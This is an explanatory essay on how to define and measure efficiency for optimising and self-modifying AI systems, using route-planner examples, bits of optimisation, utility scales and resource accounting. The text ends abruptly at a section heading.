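# How to define efficiency for an AI system that improves itself

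## What efficiency means for a problem-solving system

The efficiency of a problem-solving system is the relation between how good its solutions are and the resources it uses to find them. Engineers have long rated pumps and engines this way, and a pump is easy to rate because both quantities can be read from meters. A computer program that searches for solutions is harder to rate. Its solutions may have no natural unit of goodness, and it may use several different resources at once, such as computing time, memory, electricity, and the hours of the people who prepare its data. This difficulty becomes pressing for a program that can rewrite its own code, because it needs some test of whether a new version improves on the old one, and greater efficiency is a common candidate for that test.

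Programs of this kind are optimising systems, which search among possible outcomes or outputs for ones that rank high by some standard. A chess program searches among moves, and a chip-design tool searches among layouts. The search is hard because good outcomes are rare. *Optimization* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would produce a vehicle of any sort, and shuffling the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always stop it from working.

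### A route planner with one second or one hour

A parcel company has to visit 200 addresses, and a program chooses the order of the stops. The task consists of the addresses, the road map and any rules for the route, such as delivery hours. Solution quality is the score the company gives a route, which here is the number of kilometres it saves compared with the driver's usual round.

A resource is anything the company uses on the task and could have used on something else. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, a paper on how programs should divide up their computing time, gives an example in which several delivery fleets need their routes by 5 a.m. The company has five hours of computing time and saves the most in total by giving three hours to one fleet and two to another. Computing time is a resource here because an hour used on one fleet's routes can't be used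 on another's. A budget is the most of a resource that a system may use on a task. The parcel company's planner might have an hour overnight, or one second if a customer has just cancelled and the driver is waiting.

A planner's score depends on its budget, so one number describes it badly. Its performance profile is the best solution quality it reaches at each budget. Here are coarse profiles for three imaginary planners, in kilometres saved:

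| Planner | After 1 second | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-stop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Swapping | 40 | 150 | 170 |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 0 | 180 |

The nearest-stop planner always sends the driver to the closest address still on the list. It finishes within a second and does not use the rest of the hour. The swapping planner starts from a rough route, swaps pairs of stops, and keeps any swap that shortens the route. The exhaustive planner works through all possible routes, discarding whole groups once it can prove them too long. It reports the shortest route only when it finishes, which in this case is at the end of the hour.

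Computer scientists call the swapping planner an anytime algorithm because the company can interrupt it at any moment and still get an answer, and the answer improves with time. The exhaustive planner is a one-shot procedure, which gives no usable answer until it finishes. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) compares both profiles with an ideal one, in which quality rises smoothly from the start. Practical anytime algorithms fall somewhat short of that ideal, but they are still useful when the optimal answer can't be found or isn't worth the resources needed to find it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* lists signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and repair, and mobile robot control among such cases.

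We can use planners' profiles to compare them at a fixed time budget or at a fixed quality. With a budget of an hour, the exhaustive planner is 10 kilometres better than the swapping planner. To save 150 kilometres, the swapping planner needs a minute and the exhaustive planner an hour, sixty times as long. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to testing search algorithms, notes that people find statements of the "ten times faster" kind easier to grasp. But comparing at a fixed quality requires a rule for planners that never reach it, since the nearest-stop planner never saves 150 kilometres however long it runs.

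### Four meanings of "efficient"

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The nearest-stop planner meets this definition because it compares each stop with the others, so its work grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses. The exhaustive planner does not, because the number of possible routes grows faster than any fixed power of the number of addresses, and its shortcuts are not guaranteed to keep the running time polynomial.

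Polynomial efficiency describes how the number of steps grows with the number of addresses, so it can be a very poor guide to how long any particular round of deliveries takes to plan. A planner that needs *n*¹⁰ steps for *n* addresses is efficient in this sense, but at a billion steps a second it would take about three million years to plan a round of 200 addresses. A planner that needs 1.05ⁿ steps is inefficient in this sense, but it would plan the same round in about 17,000 steps.

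Economists instead call an arrangement efficient if nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of another. Applied to the table, a planner at a given budget is efficient if no other entry offers a larger saving in the same time or the same saving in less. The nearest-stop planner is efficient at one second, the swapping planner at one minute and the exhaustive planner at one hour. The swapping planner is not efficient at one hour, because the exhaustive planner saves 10 kilometres more in the same time. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (2023), a survey of software that designs search methods, treats a performance profile the same way, as a set of points none of which beats another on both time and quality. This definition rules out wasteful entries, but it doesn't rank the three efficient ones.

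Efficiency also depends on what the company counts as output. The planner in *Solving Orienteering with Category Constraints Using Prioritized Search* (2017), which picks sights for a tour, finds very good tours early and spends most of its remaining time confirming that nothing much better exists. If only tour quality counts, nearly all of that remaining time is wasted. But a user who wants a guarantee would value it, since the planner reports, whenever it stops, what share of the optimal score it has certainly reached.

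Another definition is the engineer's ratio of output to input. The nearest-stop planner saves 60 kilometres per second of computing. The swapping planner averages 2.5 per second over its first minute, and the exhaustive planner averages 0.05 per second over its hour. By this measure, the nearest-stop planner is 1,200 times as efficient as the exhaustive one, although the company would save three times as many kilometres by running the exhaustive planner overnight. A planner that saved one kilometre in a hundredth of a second would score even higher.

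Finally, "efficient" can mean giving the best result within a budget, which is closest to what the company needs when it has a deadline. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes a chess program that would fail by this definition because it would pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The table shows a clear but different winner for each budget: the nearest-stop planner at one second, the swapping planner at one minute, and the exhaustive planner at one hour.

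Real route planners change places in the same way. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on 212 delivery problems, giving each run an hour on a single processor thread. On the group of problems with 1,000 customers each, the commercial planner Hexaly did better on average over the hour than the open-source planner Timefold, scoring 0.026 against 0.044 on a scale where 0 means a match with the best known routes and 1 means no routes at all. By the end of the hour, Timefold was slightly ahead, with routes that took 2.34% longer than the best known, against 2.57% for Hexaly. That difference is small, and *KAYROS* presents its figures for single groups of problems only as description, so the final order is weak evidence about which planner is better.

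A very short time limit would have changed the comparison far more. The team's own planner, KAYROS, beat both rivals on these problems by either score, but it took an average of 58 seconds to load in each run, so a dispatcher with one second would have got nothing from it. Rascoussier and colleagues point out that dispatchers often have only minutes to decide, while published comparisons run for hours, and that planners ranked at one time limit could rank in any order at another.

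### What self-modification adds

In all of this, someone outside the planner applies the measure. If a manager compares three products using a poor measure, the resulting table will be misleading, but the manager may well use common sense to correct it.

A self-modifying system is an optimising system that can change its own program, including the part that searches for changes. Its successor is the version that results from such a change. The system uses the efficiency measure to choose between its present version and a possible successor, so the measure determines which program runs as well as describing how efficient it is.

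Suppose the parcel company's planner can rewrite itself as any of the three planners in the table. If it chooses by kilometres saved per second, it becomes the nearest-stop planner and gives up 120 of the 180 kilometres that an overnight run could have saved. If it chooses by the saving after one hour, it becomes the exhaustive planner and has no route ready for the driver waiting at the kerb. Each choice is correct by the measure used. Each is also hard for the planner itself to undo, because the version it chose makes the next comparison.

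The search for a better version also takes computing time. Suppose the search takes ten hours and the successor does in half an hour what used to take an hour. At one run a night, it takes twenty nights to save as much time as the search used. A company that will move to a new depot next week, with new roads and new addresses, might do better to keep the old planner. Comparing only the two finished programs would favor the successor, because that comparison leaves out the time spent on the search.

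The same accounting also bears on how far a more capable system could improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again, until the process left human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Estimating those returns requires some measure of both what the system puts into improving itself and what it gains.

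### Where the idea came from

The idea that a standard of good reasoning should include the time and effort that reasoning takes owes much to economics. In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and later a founder of AI research, complained that economic theory credited people with calculations that nobody had seen them perform. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. In one of his examples, sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations, but by looking only for clearly won positions he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates his introduction of that term to 1957. I. J. Good stated the requirement more exactly in 1971, in a phrase that Russell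 and Subramanian quote: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs."

Some AI researchers also built efficiency into their definitions of intelligence. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) defines intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to an observer like an immense space of possibilities. Its example is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures, and Lenat and Feigenbaum report that stored chemical knowledge reduced these to one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals", a definition included among the roughly seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter,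 2007). Such definitions are a minority in that collection. Five of the eighteen from AI researchers mention speed, finite computation or scarce resources. Legg and Hutter's own definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, mentions none of these.

In 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means that the ability carries over to new kinds of problems. He suggested measuring how rare an outcome a system can reach and dividing by the resources it used. After the economist Robin Hanson objected, he conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the division was naive. Muehlhauser (2013) still gave "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?*, though he admitted that it was imprecise.

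### The questions a measure has to answer

To turn the slogan into something a program could apply to itself, a designer has to answer a series of questions, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. How good is a solution, when there are no kilometres to count?
2. Which resources go into the account, and does it include the cost of building the system as well as running it?
3. How do quality and cost combine into one ranking, given that performance profiles can cross?
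4. On which problems should the systems compete, and how much should each problem weigh?
5. What is the best program for a limited machine, once the time it spends on deciding is itself a cost?
6. What can people actually measure on the AI systems that exist now?
7. When does a successor count as an improvement, and what evidence should the system demand before it makes the change?
8. What goes wrong when the system pushes the measure as high as it will go?
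9. How much of all this can a definition settle in advance?

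## Scoring how good a solution is

Kilometres saved is a good enough score when all the systems being compared plan routes for the same company. It stops working when the systems have different goals, or when a designer needs a single score for tasks as different as planning a route and playing chess.

### Utility has no fixed unit

A natural common measure is utility, the number that decision theorists assign to an outcome to show how strongly an agent prefers it. Its scale and zero point are arbitrary, because if *u* describes an agent's choices, so does *a·u* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

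A route planner might give a poor route a utility of 0, a fair one 6 and the best one 10. Multiplying each utility by 5 and adding 3 gives 3, 33 and 53. The planner will make the same choices on either scale, even between gambles, because the step from poor to fair is still one and a half times the step from fair to best. But a chess program whose average utility is 40 looks four times as good on the first scale as a planner that always finds the best route, and worse than that planner on the second.

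*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives this as the reason not to define a system's intelligence as the average utility it achieves. With one fixed utility function, we can still compare a system's results on different occasions. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as an AI capability depends on the scale and procedure people choose for measuring it.

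### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky's alternative drops the sizes of the utilities and keeps only their order. The version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a base measure, which gives each possible outcome a weight. When the outcomes are finite in number, the simplest base measure counts each of them once. The calculation then has four steps:

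1. Take the outcome that the system achieved.
2. Add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the achieved one.
3. Divide by the total weight of all possible outcomes. This gives the share that are at least as good.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share.

The score is measured in bits of optimisation, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. If a system achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a score of log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, for a solution that only one random try in a million would match.

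The parcel company's 200 addresses can be visited in about 10³⁷⁵ orders. If exactly one is best, a planner that finds it scores about 1,245 bits. The logarithm keeps such numbers manageable and lets us add scores from unrelated tasks. For example, a system that achieves a one-in-four outcome (2 bits) on one task and a one-in-eight outcome (3 bits) on an unrelated task has achieved a one-in-32 outcome (5 bits) on the pair.

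The calculation uses no utilities, so multiplying them by 5 has no effect, and a route planner and a chess program get scores in the same unit. The share is also the chance that a random draw would do at least as well. Yudkowsky therefore treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimising process produced the outcome. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this inference can fail. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries, because an optimiser would have done far better.

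Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems. Sampling can estimate only low scores. A company could draw a million random routes and learn roughly which routes are one in a million, but no feasible amount of sampling could measure a score of 1,245 bits.

### Rare solutions that are easy to find

A high score means that good outcomes are rare, but they may still be easy to find. Toby, a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, described a program that has to output ten million bits, all the same. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so printing either scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. If the bits had to encode the answer to an enormous delivery problem with only two right answers, the score would be the same. If they had to encode a pleasant song as an MP3 file, the score would be lower, because there are many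 pleasant songs.

Yudkowsky's reply treated the first task as one of alternating bits, 0101… or 1010…, which would score the same. He argued that this task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and so invent the short program without noticing. A searcher who could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find the alternating bits harder than the song. That is true, but only because the tester reveals so little. If the tester instead reported how many neighbouring pairs differ, a program could take each pair in turn, flip its second bit and every bit after that, and keep the change if the count rose. It would finish within ten million tries. There is no such simple procedure for writing a song.

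Shane Legg, who with Hutter wrote the definition of intelligence described earlier, made the general objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a misleading structure. Yudkowsky answered by separating how hard a problem feels from how good the result is. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, made one large effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. But Deep Blue still had to find good moves in every game, so he would compare it with Kasparov and its programmers with something like natural selection. Legg still objected that the proposal was supposed to measure the power of a mind, yet a very simple program on modest hardware could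 get an enormous score.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gave a cleaner example, using subtraction and Boolean satisfiability. In the subtraction problem, a program receives numbers *x* and *z* and has to find the *y* that makes *x* + *y* = *z*. In the satisfiability problem, it receives a logical formula and has to find values of true and false for the variables that make the formula true. If *y* is a 1,000-bit number, and the formula has 1,000 variables and exactly one solution, then each problem has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so solving either scores 1,000 bits. Subtraction takes only about a thousand steps, while no known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. The commenter concluded that a definition isn't very useful if it gives a desk calculator the same score as a machine that could solve all such puzzles.

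I think Legg and the commenter are right about minds and algorithms, and Yudkowsky's reply holds for outcomes. Bits of optimisation measure how high a solution ranks among the possible ones. A designer can use them to score a route, but not to compare the skill of two programs that solved different problems.

### Brute force as the baseline

If the measure ignores time, exhaustive search also gets a perfect score. Tim Tyler raised this under *Optimization*, arguing that if you ignore the number of tries and the resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually the one that checks everything. Four years later, in the discussion of Armstrong's post, another participant argued in the measure's defense that it scores what a system actually achieves. If an AI needs more than a year to finish its search and somebody will smash it in a year, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

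This defence works if the score belongs to a particular program on a particular machine with a stated budget. Exhaustive search will score differently after ten minutes than after ten years, so "the score of exhaustive search" has no meaning by itself. A designer therefore needs a score at each budget, as in a performance profile. A later section covers the difficulties with Yudkowsky's division by resources.

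Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, instead uses brute force, or trying every possible answer, as the baseline. Brute force is the easiest algorithm to invent and understand, and it gives exact answers to problems for which faster methods often give only approximate ones. Yampolskiy defines efficiency as how far an algorithm improves on brute force, intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that improve on it, and general intelligence as the ability to do so for many kinds of problem. He applies the same idea to descriptions. The brute-force way to send a message is symbol by symbol, and a shorter encoding improves on that. By this standard, the alternating string is a poor test because one short sentence describes all ten million bits.

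This gives credit to the method rather than the solution, so exhaustive search drops from full marks to none. But subtraction, which children learn at school, still scores very high. It beats brute force by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by a thousand, far more than a good satisfiability program could be expected to on the hardest formulas. Yampolskiy has a separate quantity for this, the least intelligence needed to design or understand the algorithm. Brute force would rate very low, and the AKS test, a sophisticated method for checking whether a number is prime, would rate much higher. But he says that this quantity is "not computable" given the present understanding of intelligence, and suggests using the number of scientific papers on the problem instead. That is a weak substitute, because paper counts also depend on fashion and funding.

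He also argues that a proof that no fast algorithm exists for the hardest puzzles of this type would put an upper limit on intelligence. But "fast" here has the complexity theorist's meaning, which excludes even the 1.05ⁿ-step planner mentioned earlier. That planner takes far fewer steps than a brute-force search of 2ⁿ candidates, so the proof would leave a lot of room for better design.

A more exact way to account for easy problems comes from Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* They consider every program that solves the problem and can prove its answer correct. For each program they add its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and the smallest total is the problem's difficulty:

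difficulty = min over programs *p* of [length(*p*) + log₂ steps(*p*)]

Without the proof requirement, the program "print 1" would count as a method for finding the *x* between −1 and 1 that maximizes 3*x*² + *x*, because the maximum is at *x* = 1.

The two terms trade off against each other. With 2³⁰ candidates, a short program that tries them all adds about 30 bits to the running-time term, while a program that already contains the answer typically adds about 30 bits to the length term. Alpcan and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason for adding the terms in this way. They also show that the logarithm of the number of candidates, plus some overhead, is only an upper limit on difficulty. For the alternating bits, that limit is about ten million, but the actual sum would be perhaps a few hundred bits of program and 25 bits of running time. However, a designer rarely knows the best program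 for a problem, and the best one found so far gives only another upper limit.

### Which outcomes count as possible

Every score so far depends on which possible outcomes someone chooses to list. The best delivery route scored 1,245 bits because the list held every order of the 200 addresses. If the list also included sequences that visit some addresses twice and skip others, it would hold 200²⁰⁰ sequences, and the same route would score 1,529 bits, 284 more, only because the list is longer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) gave an extreme example. If the list includes a huge number of ways of breaking the laws of physics, all ranked below the present laws, any system that leaves physics alone scores as a superb optimiser.

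MacDermott reduces the problem by weighting each outcome by its probability under a default, which is what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Outcomes that break the laws of physics then get almost no weight. The score becomes log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability of doing at least as well under the default. In an example from the discussion under the essay, someone nearly certain that a room will stay untidy gives it a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without help, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

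But it isn't always clear what the default is. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) asks whether "in the absence of" an optimiser means that the matter making up the system is gone, or that it is there but inactive. One might imagine this absence for an AI in a box, but it is much harder to imagine for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the system's output with random noise. If an AI acts on the world only through a network cable, every possible signal on the cable gets equal weight. This has the advantage that a paralysed person doesn't lose points for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that noise can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays where it is, so a random baseline would give a driver credit for just leaving the car parked.

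For software, a designer can often settle the question by setting up the task twice, once with the system and once without it, and recording what happens each time. On a single task with an agreed ranking, no base measure can score the worse of two solutions above the better one, because every outcome at least as good as the better solution is also at least as good as the worse one. The choice of base measure does affect the size of the gap between their scores, which matters when a designer adds up scores from several tasks or averages over uncertain results.

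### Rare solutions that are barely better

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong objected that the measure captures how hard a solution would be to find by chance but not how good it is. An AI's solution might score ten thousand bits more than the human one and be only slightly better. Some replies called this a strength. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. A good score should still show how rare that last improvement is, even though it is small.

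A company that pays for the search would want to know both facts. The loss becomes serious when results are uncertain. Suppose there are eight equally weighted outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 100. Plan A always gets the outcome worth 6, which is second best and scores 2 bits. Plan B gets the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits. Plan A therefore has the higher average in bits, even though plan B's average utility is 50 and plan A's is only 6.

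Altair tried to bring utility back in by measuring how fast a system raises its expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes it might bring about. He wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises, and under which constant power makes expected utility grow exponentially, so he divided the rate of increase by the absolute value of the current level. But the result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 an hour, the power is 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility leaves the system's preferences unchanged but lowers the power to 0.01. Altair suggested that having no resources at all might be a natural zero. The exponential requirement also suits a self-modifying system poorly, because it assumes that steady power compounds, when the measure should help us find out whether self-improvement compounds.

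Commenters on both essays proposed measuring how many standard deviations a choice is above the average. If a planner's options have an average utility of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a choice worth 18 scores 2. Multiplying every utility by 5 and adding 3 changes the average to 53, the standard deviation to 20 and the choice's utility to 93, but the score is still 2. This method requires a finite standard deviation. Another suggestion in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was to measure the share of the possible improvement that a planner achieves. The swapping planner saves 170 of the 180 kilometres that the best route saves, so it would score 94%. This method requires a known maximum.

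MacDermott's own attempt still gives a score in bits. It measures every utility from the worst outcome on the list, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. He found that the score depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the list raises the score to 1.58 bits. He also examined John Wentworth's method of converting utilities into probabilities, and showed that its "bits" are just units of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score.

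MacDermott and Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives a reason for these failures. It lists six formal requirements for a score: small changes should have small effects; stretching utilities should have no effect; shifting utilities should have no effect; the score should be zero when expected utility is unchanged; it should rise whenever expected utility rises; and the score of an uncertain result should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The essay proves that only expected utility, with some choice of zero and unit, meets all six. The share of the possible improvement is one such measure. Expected utility in new units hardly meets the essay's seventh, informal requirement, that the measure should be interesting.

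The same essay presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which drops the averaging requirement. A system's score is the smallest change to the default that would have produced an equally good expected result. The change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, here in bits, of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A robot that always tidies the room still scores 11 bits, and it gets nothing extra for repainting the walls if nobody wanted that. A robot that succeeds half the time scores 4.5 bits, whereas averaging would give 5.5. The proposal meets the other five formal requirements, but it still needs a default.

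### Choosing a score when the goal is known or unknown

When the goal is known and can be measured, a designer should score solutions in the goal's own units, at a stated budget, and keep the same scale across versions of the system. The parcel company, for example, can use kilometres. If tasks have different units, the designer can combine them by scoring each solution as a share of the possible improvement, which is the easiest figure to interpret when the best result is known. When it isn't known, the designer can use standard deviations above a fixed baseline instead. Bits are a useful second figure because they show whether a small gain was common or very rare.

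Some goals only rank results. For example, a judge may be able to say which of two essays is better but not by how much. Bits suit these goals, provided the designer fixes the base measure in advance and publishes it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking allows little else. Given several results over time, one can pick out the worst, the median or the best, but can't average them. Whether the goal is a ranking or a numerical score, a system may be able to meet it as written without doing what the designer intended. A later section covers this problem.

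When a system's goal is unknown, perhaps because somebody else built it, an observer has to infer the goal from the system's behaviour before scoring it. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post suggested trying every possible goal and keeping the one that gives the highest score, then noticed that this would give everything in the universe a very high score for obeying the laws of physics. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a stricter rule, accepting an inferred goal only if it takes fewer bits to state than the behaviour it predicts. For example, after thirty coin flips, an observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string and achieved 30 bits of optimization. But stating that goal takes as many bits as stating the string, so the claim explains nothing.

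A designer can avoid much of this by listing a limited set of candidate goals before looking at the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that works with one known utility function or a set of candidates. It measures how goal-directed a system's behaviour is, so the observer still needs a separate score for how good the results are.

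## Deciding which resources to count

Once the parcel company can score a route, it has to decide which resources to count as the cost of planning it. The planner uses processor time, memory, electricity, map data and some staff attention. An economist would value each of these at its opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use the company gives up. If the company's computer is idle overnight, an hour of planning at 2 a.m. costs little more than the electricity. An hour at noon costs more because it may delay customers' bookings, even though the planner takes the same steps.

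A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined resources by their opportunity cost and concluded that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, because an agent already pursuing everything it cares about has nothing else to save its resources for. That seems right. Efficiency still matters for the parcel company because it has plenty of other uses for its computer, but a designer needs to know those uses before choosing what to count.

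### How the candidates trade against each other

Computing steps are a common first choice, because a designer can count them without knowing which machine will run the program. For neural networks, designers usually count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that this count ignores how much of the work can run in parallel. A thousand processors can finish a million independent steps in the time one processor takes to do a thousand. But if each step needs the result of the one before, the extra processors save no time.

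The waiting driver notices elapsed time, but it describes the planner less directly. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that some measures of resource use depend on the hardware, the software framework or the programmer's skill. It also separates latency, the wait for one answer, from throughput, the number of answers per hour. A computer that plans routes in batches of fifty might have excellent throughput and still keep the driver waiting.

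Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, found that neither the number of operations nor the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) reliably predicts how much energy the model uses. They recommend measuring energy directly. The processor's own reading still leaves out part of the total, since data centres worldwide draw an average of 1.56 watts for every watt that goes into computing, with most of the extra going to cooling.

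Programmers can often make a program faster by using more memory. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described the range of choices for a single task. The most straightforward program is somewhere in the middle. Compressing it saves space but slows it down, because it has to unpack itself as it runs. A programmer can instead use more space to gain speed, by storing the answers to common inputs inside the program or, in the extreme case, replacing the whole program with a table of answers. Such a table is very fast but usually far too big. If a parcel company had only 30 regular customers, any of whom might order on a given day, a table of the best route for every combination would need about a billion entries.

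Data and human hours can replace computing too. A week spent timing real deliveries might save the planner a lot of searching, and a dispatcher who knows the town can quickly rule out bad routes. Opportunity cost is awkward to apply to data, though, because using a file of delivery times for one route doesn't stop anyone from using it for another. The scarce things are the hours it took to collect the data, the disk space it fills and the time it takes to read.

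### Why prices only partly help

The company could put all these resources on one scale by adding up what it pays for electricity, rented computers and wages. I think this is reasonable for resources it can buy and sell in any quantity, as long as it also records the physical amounts. Otherwise a fall in the price of electricity would make an unchanged planner look more efficient.

Information is harder to price. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* observes that two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so multiplying a unit price by the number of files doesn't give the value of a collection. Yudkowsky's example is a writer who draws on a thousand different memories to produce one essay. The memories aren't interchangeable, and the writer still has all of them afterwards, so it is unclear how much resource the essay used.

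He also argues that using market prices only passes the valuation problem to traders. If they judge badly, so will anyone who relies on their prices. The difficulty is greatest when the system is an entire economy, because the prices are then part of what we are trying to evaluate. A more capable economy might value the same resources quite differently.

### The resource balance principle

A system can compare its internal resources without market prices. Omohundro derives this method from two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, but each extra gigabyte helps less than the one before. To minimize total running time, the system should divide the memory so that a little more would save each program the same amount of time. If one program would save more time than the other, moving memory to it would shorten the total.

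Suppose the first program takes 400/*s* seconds when it has *s* gigabytes of memory and the second takes 100/*s*. If they split 12 gigabytes equally, they take about 67 and 17 seconds, or 83 in total. Extra memory would then save the first program about 11 seconds per gigabyte and the second about 3. Giving the first program 8 gigabytes and the second 4 reduces the total to 75 seconds. Extra memory would now save either program 6.25 seconds per gigabyte, so moving more memory between them wouldn't reduce the total further.

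Omohundro's resource balance principle is that the last unit of a resource should add the same expected utility in every use. He applies it to processor time, learning time, the accuracy of calculations, and the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. The principle works best when resources divide smoothly and returns diminish. If a program needs 10 gigabytes of memory to hold a table and gains nothing from 9, a system that considers only the effect of the next small transfer of memory may never discover that the table is worth having.

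Yudkowsky accepts the principle for comparing algorithms used inside an AI, because expected utility then provides a common measure. But he denies that the principle measures the AI as a whole. Even if we learned that a system would trade two units of processor time for one of memory, we wouldn't know whether memory was really twice as valuable or the system was wasting half its processor time.

The two programs show the same problem. If somebody rewrote both so badly that they took 800/*s* and 200/*s* seconds, the best split would still be 8 gigabytes and 4. The system would still be perfectly balanced, but it would take 150 seconds instead of 75. An observer can see the difference only by comparing the whole system's inputs with its outputs.

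### What to fix before counting

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives a method for accounts of this kind. Before comparing two systems, an evaluator fixes three things as well as the task and its scoring:

- The system boundary, which determines the parts and costs that belong to the system.
- The work rule, which lists the operations that count and how much each one counts for.
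- The information limit, which is the most extra help, in bits, that the system may receive about the particular task.

The least work for a given quality is then the smallest amount of counted work with which the system can reach that quality, using the most helpful input that the information limit allows:

least work(λ) = min { work(*p*) : *p* has at most λ bits and leads to the required quality }

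Here *p* is the extra input, such as a hint, and λ is the limit on its length. One successful run gives only an upper bound on the least work. Showing that the system can't do better requires ruling out every run that uses less work.

Sunehag illustrates this with a search for a single string of *n* bits. A checker accepts that string and rejects all others. The hint gives the first few bits of the string, and the program tests every string that begins with the hint, in order, until the checker accepts one. The target in the example is the string of all 1s, which comes last, so the program has to test every candidate. Each test counts as one unit of work and nothing else counts. The least work is therefore 2ⁿ⁻λ for any limit up to *n* bits, and each extra bit of hint halves the search. For a 20-bit string:

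| Information limit | Least work (tests) |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,048,576 |
| 1 bit | 524,288 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 |
| 20 bits | 1 |

We can also fix the budget and ask how many bits of help the program needs. With 1,000 tests, it needs 11 bits, because 10 would leave 1,024 candidates. These numbers apply to this search procedure under this work rule, and a different method might find the string faster.

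The correct string scores 20 bits of optimisation however the program finds it. But if the program received a 10-bit hint, the person who gave the hint supplied half of those bits. If the limit on the hint's length is high enough for the hint to contain the whole answer, the least work measures little more than the ability to copy. Sunehag therefore pays special attention to a tight limit, equal to the length of the shortest program that would produce an acceptable answer on a standard reference computer, plus a small margin. He calls the least work at that limit the depth of the task for that system.

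### Where the boundary goes

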